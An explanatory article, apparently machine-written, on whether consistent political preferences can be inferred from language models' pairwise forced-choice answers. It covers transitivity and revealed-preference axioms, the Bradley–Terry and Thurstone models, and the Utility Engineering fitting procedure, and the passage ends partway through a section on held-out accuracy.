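# Can consistent political preferences be recovered from a language model's pairwise answers?

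## What it means to infer a political preference from choices

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer political questions, and researchers want to know whether a given model favors one side. In one common method, which comes from economics and psychology, researchers ask the model which of two policies it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a ranking to the answers. They then treat the ranking as a description of the model's politics.

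A model could be asked to choose between pairs of four policies for the United States: a national carbon tax, an end to the federal death penalty, school vouchers and a longer border wall. Broadly, the American left backs the first two and the right backs the other two. The four policies make six pairs, with one question for each. Here are two sets of answers a model might give.

| Policies shown | Choice, first set | Choice, second set |
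|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax or end to death penalty | Carbon tax | Carbon tax |
| Carbon tax or vouchers | Carbon tax | Vouchers |
| Carbon tax or border wall | Carbon tax | Carbon tax |
| End to death penalty or vouchers | End to death penalty | End to death penalty |
| End to death penalty or border wall | End to death penalty | End to death penalty |
| Vouchers or border wall | Vouchers | Vouchers |

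The first set of answers yields a ranking. The carbon tax wins three comparisons, ending the death penalty wins two, vouchers win one and the wall wins none. The second set differs in one answer, which creates a cycle. The tax beats ending the death penalty, ending the death penalty beats vouchers, and vouchers beat the tax. No ordering of those three policies agrees with all three answers, although the wall still comes last.

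A consistent ranking of four policies is weak evidence that a model has political preferences. Comparing every pair takes six questions with two possible answers each, which allows 64 sets of answers. Of these, 24 form a ranking, so answers chosen by coin toss would produce one 37.5% of the time. With ten policies, that chance drops to about one in ten million.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drew pairs from 136 policy proposals in 18 areas and asked models, "Which policy would you prefer the U.S. government implement?" The models could reply only "A" or "B", a format called forced choice. The paper used the answers to place each model on a scale with simulated politicians. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, near a simulated Joe Biden at −9.4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored +3.0, and a simulated Donald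 Trump scored +9.7. The answers support such scores only if several assumptions hold.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent rates one thing above another. A preference relation collects all such comparisons over a set of options. The usual notation is x ≻ y when the chooser prefers x to y, x ∼ y when the chooser is indifferent, and x ≽ y when either holds, so that x is at least as good as y for the chooser.

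Economists usually require a preference relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that the same rule holds for "at least as good as".

Completeness requires that any two options can be compared, but people often have no settled comparison between two things. The encyclopedia's example is comparing the destruction of the pyramids of Giza with the extinction of the giant panda, where more reflection might never produce an answer. A forced choice hides such gaps because the model has to print a letter whether it has a preference, is indifferent or has no basis for comparison. Since the prompt forces the answers to be complete, they can't be used to test whether the model's preferences are.

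Transitivity is hard to satisfy when options differ only slightly. Someone may be indifferent between $15.00 and $15.01, between $15.01 and $15.02, and so on up to $25, but still care a lot whether the minimum wage is $15 or $25.

Preferences should be transitive because they should be able to guide a choice. If a model's preferences over three policies form a cycle, they don't determine which of the three it favors. This argument applies better here than the best-known one, the money pump, in which a collector with cyclic preferences over three stamps pays ten cents for each swap and ends up with the original stamp and less money. The money pump has limited force for a model answering survey questions, because the model doesn't pay for anything.

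When both properties hold over a finite set, numbers can always represent the preferences. The proof is short. Give each option a score equal to the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything y is, so x scores no lower. If the chooser strictly prefers x, then x scores higher, because x counts itself and y does not count x. In the first set of answers above, the four policies score 4, 3, 2 and 1. Such a score is a utility. The converse is also true, since numbers themselves stand in a complete and transitive order: on a finite set, as Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, sets out, a relation has a utility representation exactly when it is complete and transitive. The cycle has none. (The matching conditions for choices from longer menus or within budgets come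 in the next section.)

Only the order of these numbers has meaning. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 1,000, 3, 2 and −50. This matters when researchers average the scores. Suppose a model ranks the carbon tax first, vouchers second, the wall third and ending the death penalty last. With scores of 4 to 1, the left's two policies and the right's two both average 2.5. Raising the top score to 10 would put the left ahead, and lowering the bottom score to −10 instead would put the right ahead, even though the model's preferences are the same in each case. To measure how much a model favors one side, researchers need information beyond the order, which they usually get from how often the model gives each answer.

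### How a model produces an answer

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore return "A" one time and "B" the next. The model's choice probability for an option is the share of repeated answers in which it chooses that option over another.

A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The model first gives each candidate answer a score, s, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities. With only two possible answers,

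P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)/T)).

A model that prints "A" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 will print it about 84% of the time at 0.5 and about 60% at 2. At 0, the software always takes the likelier answer, so a study run at that temperature cannot distinguish a 51% tendency from a 99% one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose method Phan and colleagues adopted, put most prompts to each model ten times at a temperature of 1. For the two models it checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the average fitted utilities barely changed with temperature (correlations above 0.99).

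After training a model on a huge body of text, developers continue with post-training, which rewards some kinds of answer over others. Post-training can shift a model's political answers even when it does not target them. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on about 1,000 prompts to discuss left-wing and right-wing subjects in the same way. None of these prompts asked it to choose between policies, yet its position on their scale moved from −8.1 to −5.0. A ranking fitted to one version of a model may therefore not describe a later version.

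Finally, researchers commonly send each question in a separate call with no conversation history, as *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) did with its 100 prompts. A person who answers six questions in a row may remember the first answer and try to stay consistent with it, but a model prompted this way cannot. Any consistency across its six answers has to come from the trained model or from wording that the prompts share, and any contradiction has to come from random sampling or from something in the prompts.

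### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices reveal. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states altogether, though most economists did not follow him. Even for people, inferring preferences from choices depends on the hypothesis that the chooser is picking the best available option. Dean notes that when he buys a bottle in a large wine shop, it is almost certainly not his favorite in the shop, since he has not looked at every bottle. A choice can also hide indifference, as when someone who does not care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle still leaves with one of them.

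Researchers use the terms "stated preference" and "revealed preference" inconsistently for language models. Mazeika and colleagues ask a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and they classify this as mainly stated preference. Phan and colleagues use the same procedure but report "revealed policy preferences". *Alignment Revisited* (2025) instead defines a stated preference as a principle the model gives in reply to an abstract prompt, and a revealed preference as its decision in a concrete scenario.

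Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that such a scenario is still hypothetical, since telling a model that it controls a runaway trolley gives it no evidence that the trolley exists. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks, such as sorting a short list or one twice as long, and then had to carry out the one they chose. It is debatable whether a longer task is a burden to a model. The paper avoids this question by defining preference as a disposition to choose, and its design at least gives each choice a real consequence.

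When a model chooses a carbon tax over an alternative, its answer does not cause the tax to be enacted. Nearly everything published as a model's revealed political preference is therefore, strictly speaking, a set of answers to hypothetical questions. These answers still matter, because answering questions is much of what chatbots do and users read the replies. But they do not show that the model would act to bring about the policy it chose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) argues more generally that pairwise answers establish a ranking of outcomes, and that a separate test is needed to show whether the top-ranked outcome motivates the model.

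### Preferring a policy and knowing which side it is on

Some pairwise questions about politics test a model's knowledge rather than its preferences. In *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, Wu (2025) asked three models which of two U.S. federal agencies people perceive as more liberal. Wu ran all 7,503 pairs of 123 agencies three times each and fitted a score to every agency. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a survey of federal executives, which serves as an approximate answer key. A model could put the Environmental Protection Agency at the liberal end and the immigration enforcement agency at the conservative end without favoring either.

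Attia and Chudziak tested similar knowledge by asking seven models which of four Japanese or South Korean parties emphasized an issue most in its manifesto. The models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When asked to rate a single party's emphasis on a four-level scale, they were right 22.4% of the time, worse than the 37.9% they would have scored by giving the same answer to every question. So a model can order parties well without having a reliable scale for rating them.

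Both kinds of question can produce a transitive ranking, and the same statistics will fit both, so consistency can't distinguish them. The prompts may differ by only a sentence. To simulate a politician, Mazeika and colleagues put "You are Joe Biden" before their usual question, and the answers then show what the model has learned about Biden. Answers to the usual question alone are supposed to show the model's own preferences, but a choice of "A" or "B" can't rule out that the model is still playing some character, such as the kind of assistant its developers wanted.

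### Three hypotheses about the answers

The simplest hypothesis is that a model has one stable ranking and that its answers scatter around it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) formalizes this for seven moral principles as a single order that the model's answer to each pair matches with a probability of at least 0.5, or at least 0.9 in a stricter version. Substantial evidence supports the hypothesis. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes of many kinds, and for the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. For the seven newer models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, one fitted ranking per model predicted policy choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 92.1%.

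A rival hypothesis is that a model has several internally consistent rankings and that each answer comes from one of them. Suppose one ranking puts a carbon tax first, ending the death penalty second and vouchers third, while another puts ending the death penalty first, vouchers second and the tax third. Both put ending the death penalty above vouchers. If the model uses the first ranking to compare the tax with ending the death penalty, and the second to compare vouchers with the tax, its answers form the cycle in the table. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue for this view in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They say we should expect it because models learn from millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from many annotators who may not share a standard. They claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and take no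 position on the internal mechanism. Their tests covered jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, so extending the view to policy is a conjecture. If it holds, a single "average" ranking could mislead, because each answer a user sees would come from one of the several rankings.

There may also be little to recover, and the context of the question may produce much of the answer. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models play survey respondents from Chile, France and Brazil and choose between policy proposals. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices. For one model, stating that the ends of a left–right scale in the prompt meant "extreme left" and "extreme right" changed 20.5% to 28.1% of its choices. These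 comparisons were run at temperature 0, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the changes. However, the models were imitating particular people, and their answers may be more stable when they have no role to play.

The hypotheses can each be partly true. A model might rank a carbon tax far above a border wall under any wording, but choose between two policies it barely distinguishes based on which is presented first. Testing the hypotheses also requires different experiments. Repeating one prompt many times can help to distinguish a single noisy ranking from a mixture of several. It cannot distinguish either from an effect of the context, because one wording could produce the same orderly ranking every time and another wording could produce a different one.

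## What the revealed-preference axioms can test

In a 1938 paper, Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and gave a condition that choices have to meet, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket X when basket Y would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for X over Y. Under the weak axiom, the same shopper never buys Y when X would have cost no more.

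Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for $10. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves, again for $10. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8. Together they reveal a preference for each basket over the other, and no fixed ranking in which more food is better can explain both purchases.

Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains in 1950. His strong axiom forbids any cycle, such as choices that reveal a preference for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) points out that the extension makes no difference when there are only two goods. With three or more goods, choices can form a cycle even though no two of them contradict each other directly.

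Hal Varian's generalized axiom, from 1982, allows for indifference. On occasion t, the shopper faces prices p_t and buys basket x_t. Basket x_s, bought on occasion s, would have cost p_t·x_s at those prices. The purchase reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t, and a strict preference if x_s would have cost less. The generalized axiom forbids only cycles that contain a strict preference, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) also describe it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A cycle of exact ties is allowed because the shopper may be indifferent between the baskets.

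Sydney Afriat had already proved in 1967 why a condition of this kind is the right one. In the form that Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives, Afriat's theorem states that for a finite list of prices and baskets the following are equivalent:

- The data satisfy the generalized axiom.
- There are numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t above zero, such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for all s and t.
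- There is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in the goods, for which each basket was the best one within its budget.

The u's are utility levels and each λ is the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. A computer can find these values, or show that none exist, by solving a set of linear inequalities. The equivalence also means, as Andrews notes, that if a chooser passes, no further test of the same data can show that the choices don't maximize some utility. The utility function need not be unique, and many functions usually fit budget data.

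### What remains with two options

When a model must choose between two policies, the weak axiom requires only that it give the same answer each time the question is repeated. No other question contains both policies, so no other answer can directly contradict, say, the choice of a carbon tax over school vouchers. At temperature 0 with an identical prompt, the software almost guarantees the same answer. At temperature 1, a model that picks the tax 70% of the time will give different answers in 42% of pairs of repetitions. Researchers therefore usually work with the majority answer or with choice probabilities, for which transitivity needs restating. The strong axiom also requires that the answers not form a cycle.

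The generalized axiom rules out almost no pattern of pairwise answers. In a shop, a basket cheaper than the chosen one must be strictly worse, since the shopper could have bought it plus more of something for the same money. Policies in a survey question have no prices, so picking one shows at most that it is at least as good as the other. A model that was indifferent among all policies could give any set of answers without violating the axiom. Every test for cycles in forced choices therefore assumes that each answer expresses a strict preference.

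### How often random answers pass

Economists judge the power of such a test by how often random choices would fail it. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of answers, of which n! form a ranking. Coin tosses would therefore pass 75% of the time with three options (6 of 8 sets), about 12% with five (120 of 1,024), and about 0.24% with seven (5,040 of 2^21). A consistent ranking is fairly convincing evidence against random choice if it covers seven policies, but almost no evidence if it covers only three.

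For larger sets, researchers usually take three options at a time and count cycles. Two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cyclic, so random answers produce a cycle 25% of the time. By comparison, Mazeika and colleagues found a rate of under 1% for their largest models.

A pass-or-fail test is also too harsh when there are many options. A model with a perfectly consistent ranking of seven policies that errs independently on 5% of its answers would pass only about 47% of the time, and some of those passes would come from errors that produce a slightly different ranking. Failing the full test is therefore weak evidence of inconsistent preferences by itself, and the share of cyclic triads is more informative.

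Evidence on whether language models have transitive preferences has become more favorable. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reported poor transitivity, with pairwise preferences that were sometimes cyclic. A few months later, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and found that they generally satisfied the axiom. Only versions that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions violated it. An untuned model that chooses each option about half the time in every pair has no clear majority preferences that could conflict, so these violations don't necessarily count against tuning.

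### Larger menus

Showing three or more options at once gives a model many more chances to contradict itself. The best-known conditions on such choices are these:

- Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called α: an option chosen from a large menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. If a model picks the carbon tax from a menu of tax, vouchers and wall, it should pick the tax over vouchers alone.
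- Expansion consistency, Sen's β: if two options are both acceptable choices from a small menu, then a larger menu can't make one acceptable and the other not.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding an option doesn't change how the chooser ranks the options already there. Some researchers use a stronger version, in which the odds between two options have to stay the same.

Asking about every possible menu gives a much more powerful test than asking only about pairs. The table shows how often random answers would fit a single ranking under each design, for a chooser that always names exactly one option.

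| Policies | Pairs only | Every menu of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% (3 questions) | 25% (4 questions) |
| 4 | 37.5% (6 questions) | 0.12% (11 questions) |
| 5 | 12% (10 questions) | about 1 in 2.6 billion (26 questions) |

With three policies, one extra question that offers all three at once adds a test of consistency. To pass, the model has to pick the policy that won both of its pairwise comparisons.

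Models violate these conditions more often than transitivity. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay had four small open models recommend films in scenarios built from MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings. Pairwise transitivity failed in 5–13% of cases, independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30–59%, and contraction in 37–65%.

Those rates aren't directly comparable, because random answers violate the conditions at different rates. Random answers make a triad cyclic 25% of the time. If a chooser picks at random from a menu and then from a smaller menu containing the first pick, the picks will differ half the time when the smaller menu is a pair, and more often when it is larger. So the models probably did better than chance on transitivity, and possibly no better than chance on contraction. The difference between pairs and menus remains after correcting for chance,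 but it is smaller than in the raw figures.

Expansion consistency failed in only 4–6% of cases, even though it also concerns menus. One likely reason is that the condition applies only when two options are both acceptable, so few cases can violate it. A chooser that always names a single option can't violate it.

Models sometimes choose consistently from menus. The documentation for the software package PrefGraph, *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, describes tests in which GPT-4o-mini chose among five possible actions in workplace scenarios, with 15 menus for each case. At temperature 0, between 74% and 92% of cases satisfied the strong axiom, depending on the type of task. Random answers to 15 menus would satisfy it less than 0.4% of the time. In the task with the lowest rate, adding a third option often reversed the choice between the other two. The tests covered one small model and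 no political tasks, but they suggest that menu failures depend a good deal on the options.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, examined the probabilities behind models' answers at the level of single tokens, the units of text a model produces. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk, replying with one letter. The researchers read the internal scores for each letter from the open models and mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers for the closed ones. They then turned six axioms into indices from 0 to 1.

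| Axiom | What the index measures | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Probability that falls on the permitted letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Equal probability for two identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Higher probability for a portfolio with more return and less risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | A point of indifference on the path between a better and a worse portfolio | 1.000 |
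| Transitivity | No reversal in a chain of three | 0.857–1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Unchanged odds after adding a clearly worse portfolio | 0.122–0.920 |

Completeness here measures only whether the model chooses one of the options on the menu, so a model with no view about the portfolios can still score 1. The low reflexivity scores come from a position effect, which Buchanan and Foster removed from most of the other measures by showing each menu in both orders and averaging. For transitivity, they scored only triads whose first two answers formed a chain (A over B, B over C), so random answers would score 0.5 rather than 0.75. The lowest score, from Claude 4.5 Haiku, is high even by this stricter standard.

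Buchanan and Foster's index for irrelevant alternatives is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between the original two portfolios. If the odds of choosing A over B rise from 2:1 to 30:1, the index falls to 0.125, although A remains the favorite. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's choice flipped. They conclude that the models' ordering of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. If the same holds for policies, findings about which of two policies a model favors are more reliable than findings about how strongly it favors one.

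### Budgets and priced surveys

A budget offers a whole range of combinations at once, but Crawford and Tian show that whether this makes the test stricter depends on the design. In their example, a shopper makes one choice on each of two crossing budgets. With two goods, 82% of all possible pairs of choices satisfy the generalized axiom, and with three goods, about 95% do. They prove that for a fixed number of budgets, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying across goods.

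Extra budgets can't weaken the test and usually tighten it, while extra goods weaken it. A violation needs a cycle, and at least one step in any cycle requires the shopper to concentrate spending on goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. When there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread it thinly over all of them, so few choices are concentrated enough to complete a cycle. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent when dividing budgets between two goods. Andrews suggests that richer settings may be more demanding, but they would need more budgets, rather than more goods, to be so.

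Surveys have no budgets, so *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2024) adds them. In its priced survey method, people answer the same questions many times, and each time their answers must satisfy a budget equation. Suppose two statements have prices of 1 and 2 and the budget is 12. A respondent rating agreement from 0 to 10 could answer 8 and 2, 4 and 4, or 0 and 6, and must give up two points on the first statement to gain one on the second. In other rounds, answers are measured down from the top of a scale instead of up from zero. This is necessary because a respondent's ideal answer may lie anywhere on the scale, whereas the theory assumes that a shopper always wants more.

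Without the assumption that more is better, indifference is again a problem, because Seror shows that a utility function giving every answer the same value fits any data. To get a real test, he requires that utility at each chosen answer increase toward a single ideal point on every question. Each round then limits where that point can be, and the data pass if at least one location is consistent with every round and the reoriented choices satisfy the generalized axiom.

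He tried this on 469 people in France just after the 2024 European election, with one statement about supporting disadvantaged groups and another about supporting groups that contribute to the economy. After answering freely, each person completed 19 constrained rounds. On average, a single ideal point could account for 82% of a person's rounds, and for the median person the best-fitting points covered less than 1% of the possible answers. Random answers never fit completely, which is reassuring about the design, but the right comparison for the 82% is the share of rounds that random answers typically satisfy, which would be well above zero.

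*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied the method to 39 models in October 2024. The models rated five statements from 0 to 5, such as whether it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. They answered one unconstrained round, then 160 constrained rounds that combined 32 corners of the answer space with five sets of prices. Because models often got the arithmetic wrong, each constrained prompt listed 100 valid combinations and asked the model to choose one.

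Even the best models violated the generalized axiom, so Seror measured how badly each one failed with the critical cost efficiency index. This index is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear when a choice counts as beating only alternatives that cost at most e times the budget. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. Seror compared each model with 1,000 sets of random choices from the same menus. Two models, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, passed at the 1% significance level, meaning at most 1% of the random sets scored as high. Five more passed at 5%, and two others at 10%.

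Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level, more than the two or so expected by chance. Still, 30 of the 39 did not pass even at 10%, and the lowest index among the seven was 0.333. The menus may be partly responsible, since a model's favorite combination may not have been among the 100 offered. Several models chose "Option 1" every time, and one version of Mistral Medium wrote that its answer was just a random selection.

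The index also has a problem because it shrinks budgets toward a fixed point, and budgets that start from different corners have no such point in common. The 2026 revision of Seror's theory paper avoids the index for this reason. The comparison with random choices is still informative, but it supports only the conclusion that a handful of models from 2024 answered more consistently than chance would predict.

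### A rule with no politics in it

A program that always picks the option with more characters would rank "an end to the federal death penalty", "a national carbon tax", "a longer border wall" and "school vouchers" in that order, because they have 35, 21, 20 and 15 characters. Lengths are numbers, so the ranking is transitive. An option's length doesn't depend on which other options are offered, so the program also satisfies contraction, expansion and independence of irrelevant alternatives. It passes every axiom and ranks both of the American left's policies above both of the right's, although it processes only their length.

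Andrews accepts that choices satisfying all the axioms maximize some objective, but that the objective could be arbitrary. He proposes penalizing violations during training, and a developer who did so could produce a model that satisfies the axioms regardless of its objective.

The best reply is that the program passes only because the test treats each string of text as an option, while researchers want to know about policies. If a researcher replaces "school vouchers" with "publicly funded vouchers that parents can spend at private schools", the program will switch to choosing vouchers over the carbon tax. If both phrases stand for the same policy, the program has answered one question in two ways and broken the weak axiom. Andrews tests for this by writing several descriptions of each problem and counting any contradiction between them.

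Rewording the policy descriptions won't identify every program that lacks political preferences. A program that picks whichever policy newspapers mention more often would give the same answers under any description, but it has no more political preferences than the program that counts characters. At best, the axioms can establish that a model ranks policies rather than the sentences describing them.

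### Whether choices can be inconsistent by themselves

Sen came to doubt the conditions he had named. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that choices, unlike statements, can't contradict each other until someone specifies what the chooser is trying to do. For example, a polite guest takes one of two apples from a bowl, but takes nothing when that apple is the only one left. This violates contraction, because the guest chooses the apple from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. Yet the guest can coherently want an apple and not want to take the last one.

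A model could do the same with policies if it avoids the most far-reaching proposal on offer. It would choose a minimum wage of $12 over one of $15, but choose $15 if $20 were also an option. Pairwise questions avoid this problem because they always offer two options, but Sen's argument still partly applies. A chooser who decides by cost when two policies differ a lot in cost, and by fairness when they don't, can choose in a cycle and still have a clear purpose.

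Researchers can answer this objection by claiming less for the axioms. Fitting a ranking to a model's answers assumes that one order of the policies, the same for every question, produced them. That assumption is false of the polite guest, even if the guest is reasonable. A violation is therefore evidence against the ranking, but it does not settle whether the chooser is irrational. Researchers can also narrow the purpose in advance, as Andrews recommends, by giving the model one fixed role and testing consistency only within it.

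Sen's argument is still useful after a violation, because researchers can propose a purpose behind the model's choices and test that instead. If the model avoids the highest figure, adding $25 to the menu should move its choice from $15 to $20. The proposed purpose has to make predictions like this, because otherwise anyone could make any set of answers consistent by treating "$15 when $20 is available" and "$15 when it isn't" as two different options.

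## Fitting one ranking to variable answers

A test for cycles in majority answers ignores how large each majority is. If a model chooses a carbon tax over school vouchers only 51% of the time, the test counts a win for the tax, although the model picks vouchers almost as often. To account for the size of each majority, researchers fit rankings to choice probabilities.

He and Natenzon (2023) explain in *Moderate Utility* that a choice probability can describe either a population or one person. An 80% probability of choosing a tax may mean that four in five people always prefer it, or that one person picks it four times out of five. Repeated answers from a language model look like the second case, but under the mixture hypothesis they are closer to the first, with several rankings inside the model in place of several people.

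Small samples give rough estimates of these probabilities. If a model's true choice probability is 50%, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A formula that links the pairs lets researchers pool many rough estimates. It also makes predictions that researchers can test against the answers.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose a model chooses policy A over policy B 80% of the time, and B over policy C 70% of the time. If its majority answers are transitive, it will choose A over C at least half the time. Predicting an exact figure requires an assumption about how strengths of preference combine.

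In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the odds of choosing A over B are 4 to 1 and the odds of choosing B over C are 7 to 3, then the odds of choosing A over C are 4 times 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 90%.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. So take any policy as a reference point, and give each policy x a score λ_x equal to the log odds of choosing x over the reference. Going from x to the reference and then to y gives log odds of λ_x − λ_y, and therefore

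P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(λ_x − λ_y))).

With C as the reference, the scores in the example are 0 for C, 0.85 for B and 2.23 for A. These scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo published in 1928 for rating chess players and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen arguments that lead to the model, including Good's.

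Bradley–Terry assumes that every policy has one score, whatever its opponent. Language models don't have to satisfy this assumption, even though the formula has the same form as the one that turns their internal scores into a probability of printing "A". A language model computes its score for "A" from the whole prompt, which contains both policies, so a carbon tax could do well against vouchers and badly against a border wall for reasons specific to each pair.

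Now suppose the model chooses A over C only 55% of the time. The majority answers still contain no cycle and fit the ranking A, B, C perfectly. But the choice probabilities contradict the Bradley–Terry model, which requires A to be chosen over C about 90% of the time.

Whether 55% is convincing evidence against the formula depends on the number of answers per pair. With 20 answers, the discrepancy is about 2.3 standard errors, and a study that checks thousands of triads will find many that large by chance. With 100 answers, the same discrepancy is over five standard errors.

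### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a different account in 1927. Each time a chooser compares two options, each option's utility is a random draw from a bell curve, and the chooser picks whichever draw is higher. Option x has an average utility μ_x and a spread (standard deviation) σ_x. If the draws are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, so

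P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

When all options have the same spread, this model hardly differs from Bradley–Terry. In the example, 80% corresponds to a distance of 0.84 on the standard normal curve and 70% to 0.52. Adding these distances predicts that A beats C 91% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data very similarly.

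Giving each option its own spread lets the model fit a much wider range of answers. Suppose C's spread is about eight times that of A or B. Most of the randomness in any comparison with C then comes from C, so A's advantage over B makes little difference, and the formula predicts that A beats C about 75% of the time. He and Natenzon show that models of this kind must still satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, which here requires A to beat C more than 70% of the time, the smaller of the two original percentages.

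| Assumption | A over C, given 80% and 70% | Allows 75%? | Allows 55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers follow one order | 50% or more | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstone with separate spreads | Above 70% | Yes | No |
| Bradley–Terry | About 90% | No | No |
| Thurstone with equal spreads | About 91% | No | No |

Separate spreads are worth allowing because answers that violate Bradley–Terry are not always a sign of confusion. In an old example that He and Natenzon retell, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child would always take a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one. Bradley–Terry implies that adding the bell should then settle the choice between bicycle and pony, but it doesn't. A language model could likewise always prefer a slightly improved carbon tax to the original and still choose about evenly between either version and school vouchers, because the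 tax and vouchers are hard to compare.

### The procedure in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues used Thurstone's model with separate spreads. Their procedure had six steps:

1. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact and a U.S. carbon tax. These make 124,750 pairs.
2. They began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. For each pair, they used a forced choice to ask the model which state of the world it would prefer, in most cases ten times at a temperature of 1.
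3. They repeated the question with the two outcomes in the opposite order, and averaged the answers into a single choice probability.
4. They fitted an average utility and a spread for every outcome, choosing the values that best matched the choice probabilities.
5. They picked new pairs whose fitted averages were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far. After asking about a batch of these, they refitted the utilities and repeated the process.
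6. They used the fitted utilities to predict choices that they had left out of the fitting.

Choosing pairs adaptively reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions, such as whether a model would prefer a kayak or an asteroid impact, reveal very little. For the same number of questions, adaptive selection gave higher accuracy than choosing pairs at random.

Across the 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, the probability of a cycle fell sharply with size, to under 1% in the largest. Held-out accuracy rose steadily with size, and larger models chose more decisively. The paper concludes that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

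The newest of these models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, date from 2024. The fit is also good for later models, with 92.1% accuracy on policies in Zhou and Ackerman's 2026 replication.

Cycles could have become rarer because preferences became more consistent, more decisive, or both, since the paper measures how likely sampled preferences are to form a cycle. A model that fit Bradley–Terry exactly, with the 80%, 70% and 90% above, would still produce a cycle in about 11% of single draws of the three answers. Strengthening its preferences without changing their order would lower that figure. A rate below 1% requires a model to be both decisive and consistent, but the downward trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

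Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple statistical predictors, to estimate an outcome's average utility and spread from the model's internal activity as it processed that outcome. As models got larger, the probes' accuracy approached that of the fitted utilities. This supports the assumption that each outcome has a score that doesn't depend on the outcome it is compared with. It doesn't establish what the score measures, because a probe could succeed by detecting how pleasant a description sounds.

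### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues calculated accuracy by reducing each choice probability to a winner. A prediction counts as correct if it falls on the same side of 50% as the observed probability, so a prediction of 90% is correct whether the model chose that option 99% or 55% of the time.

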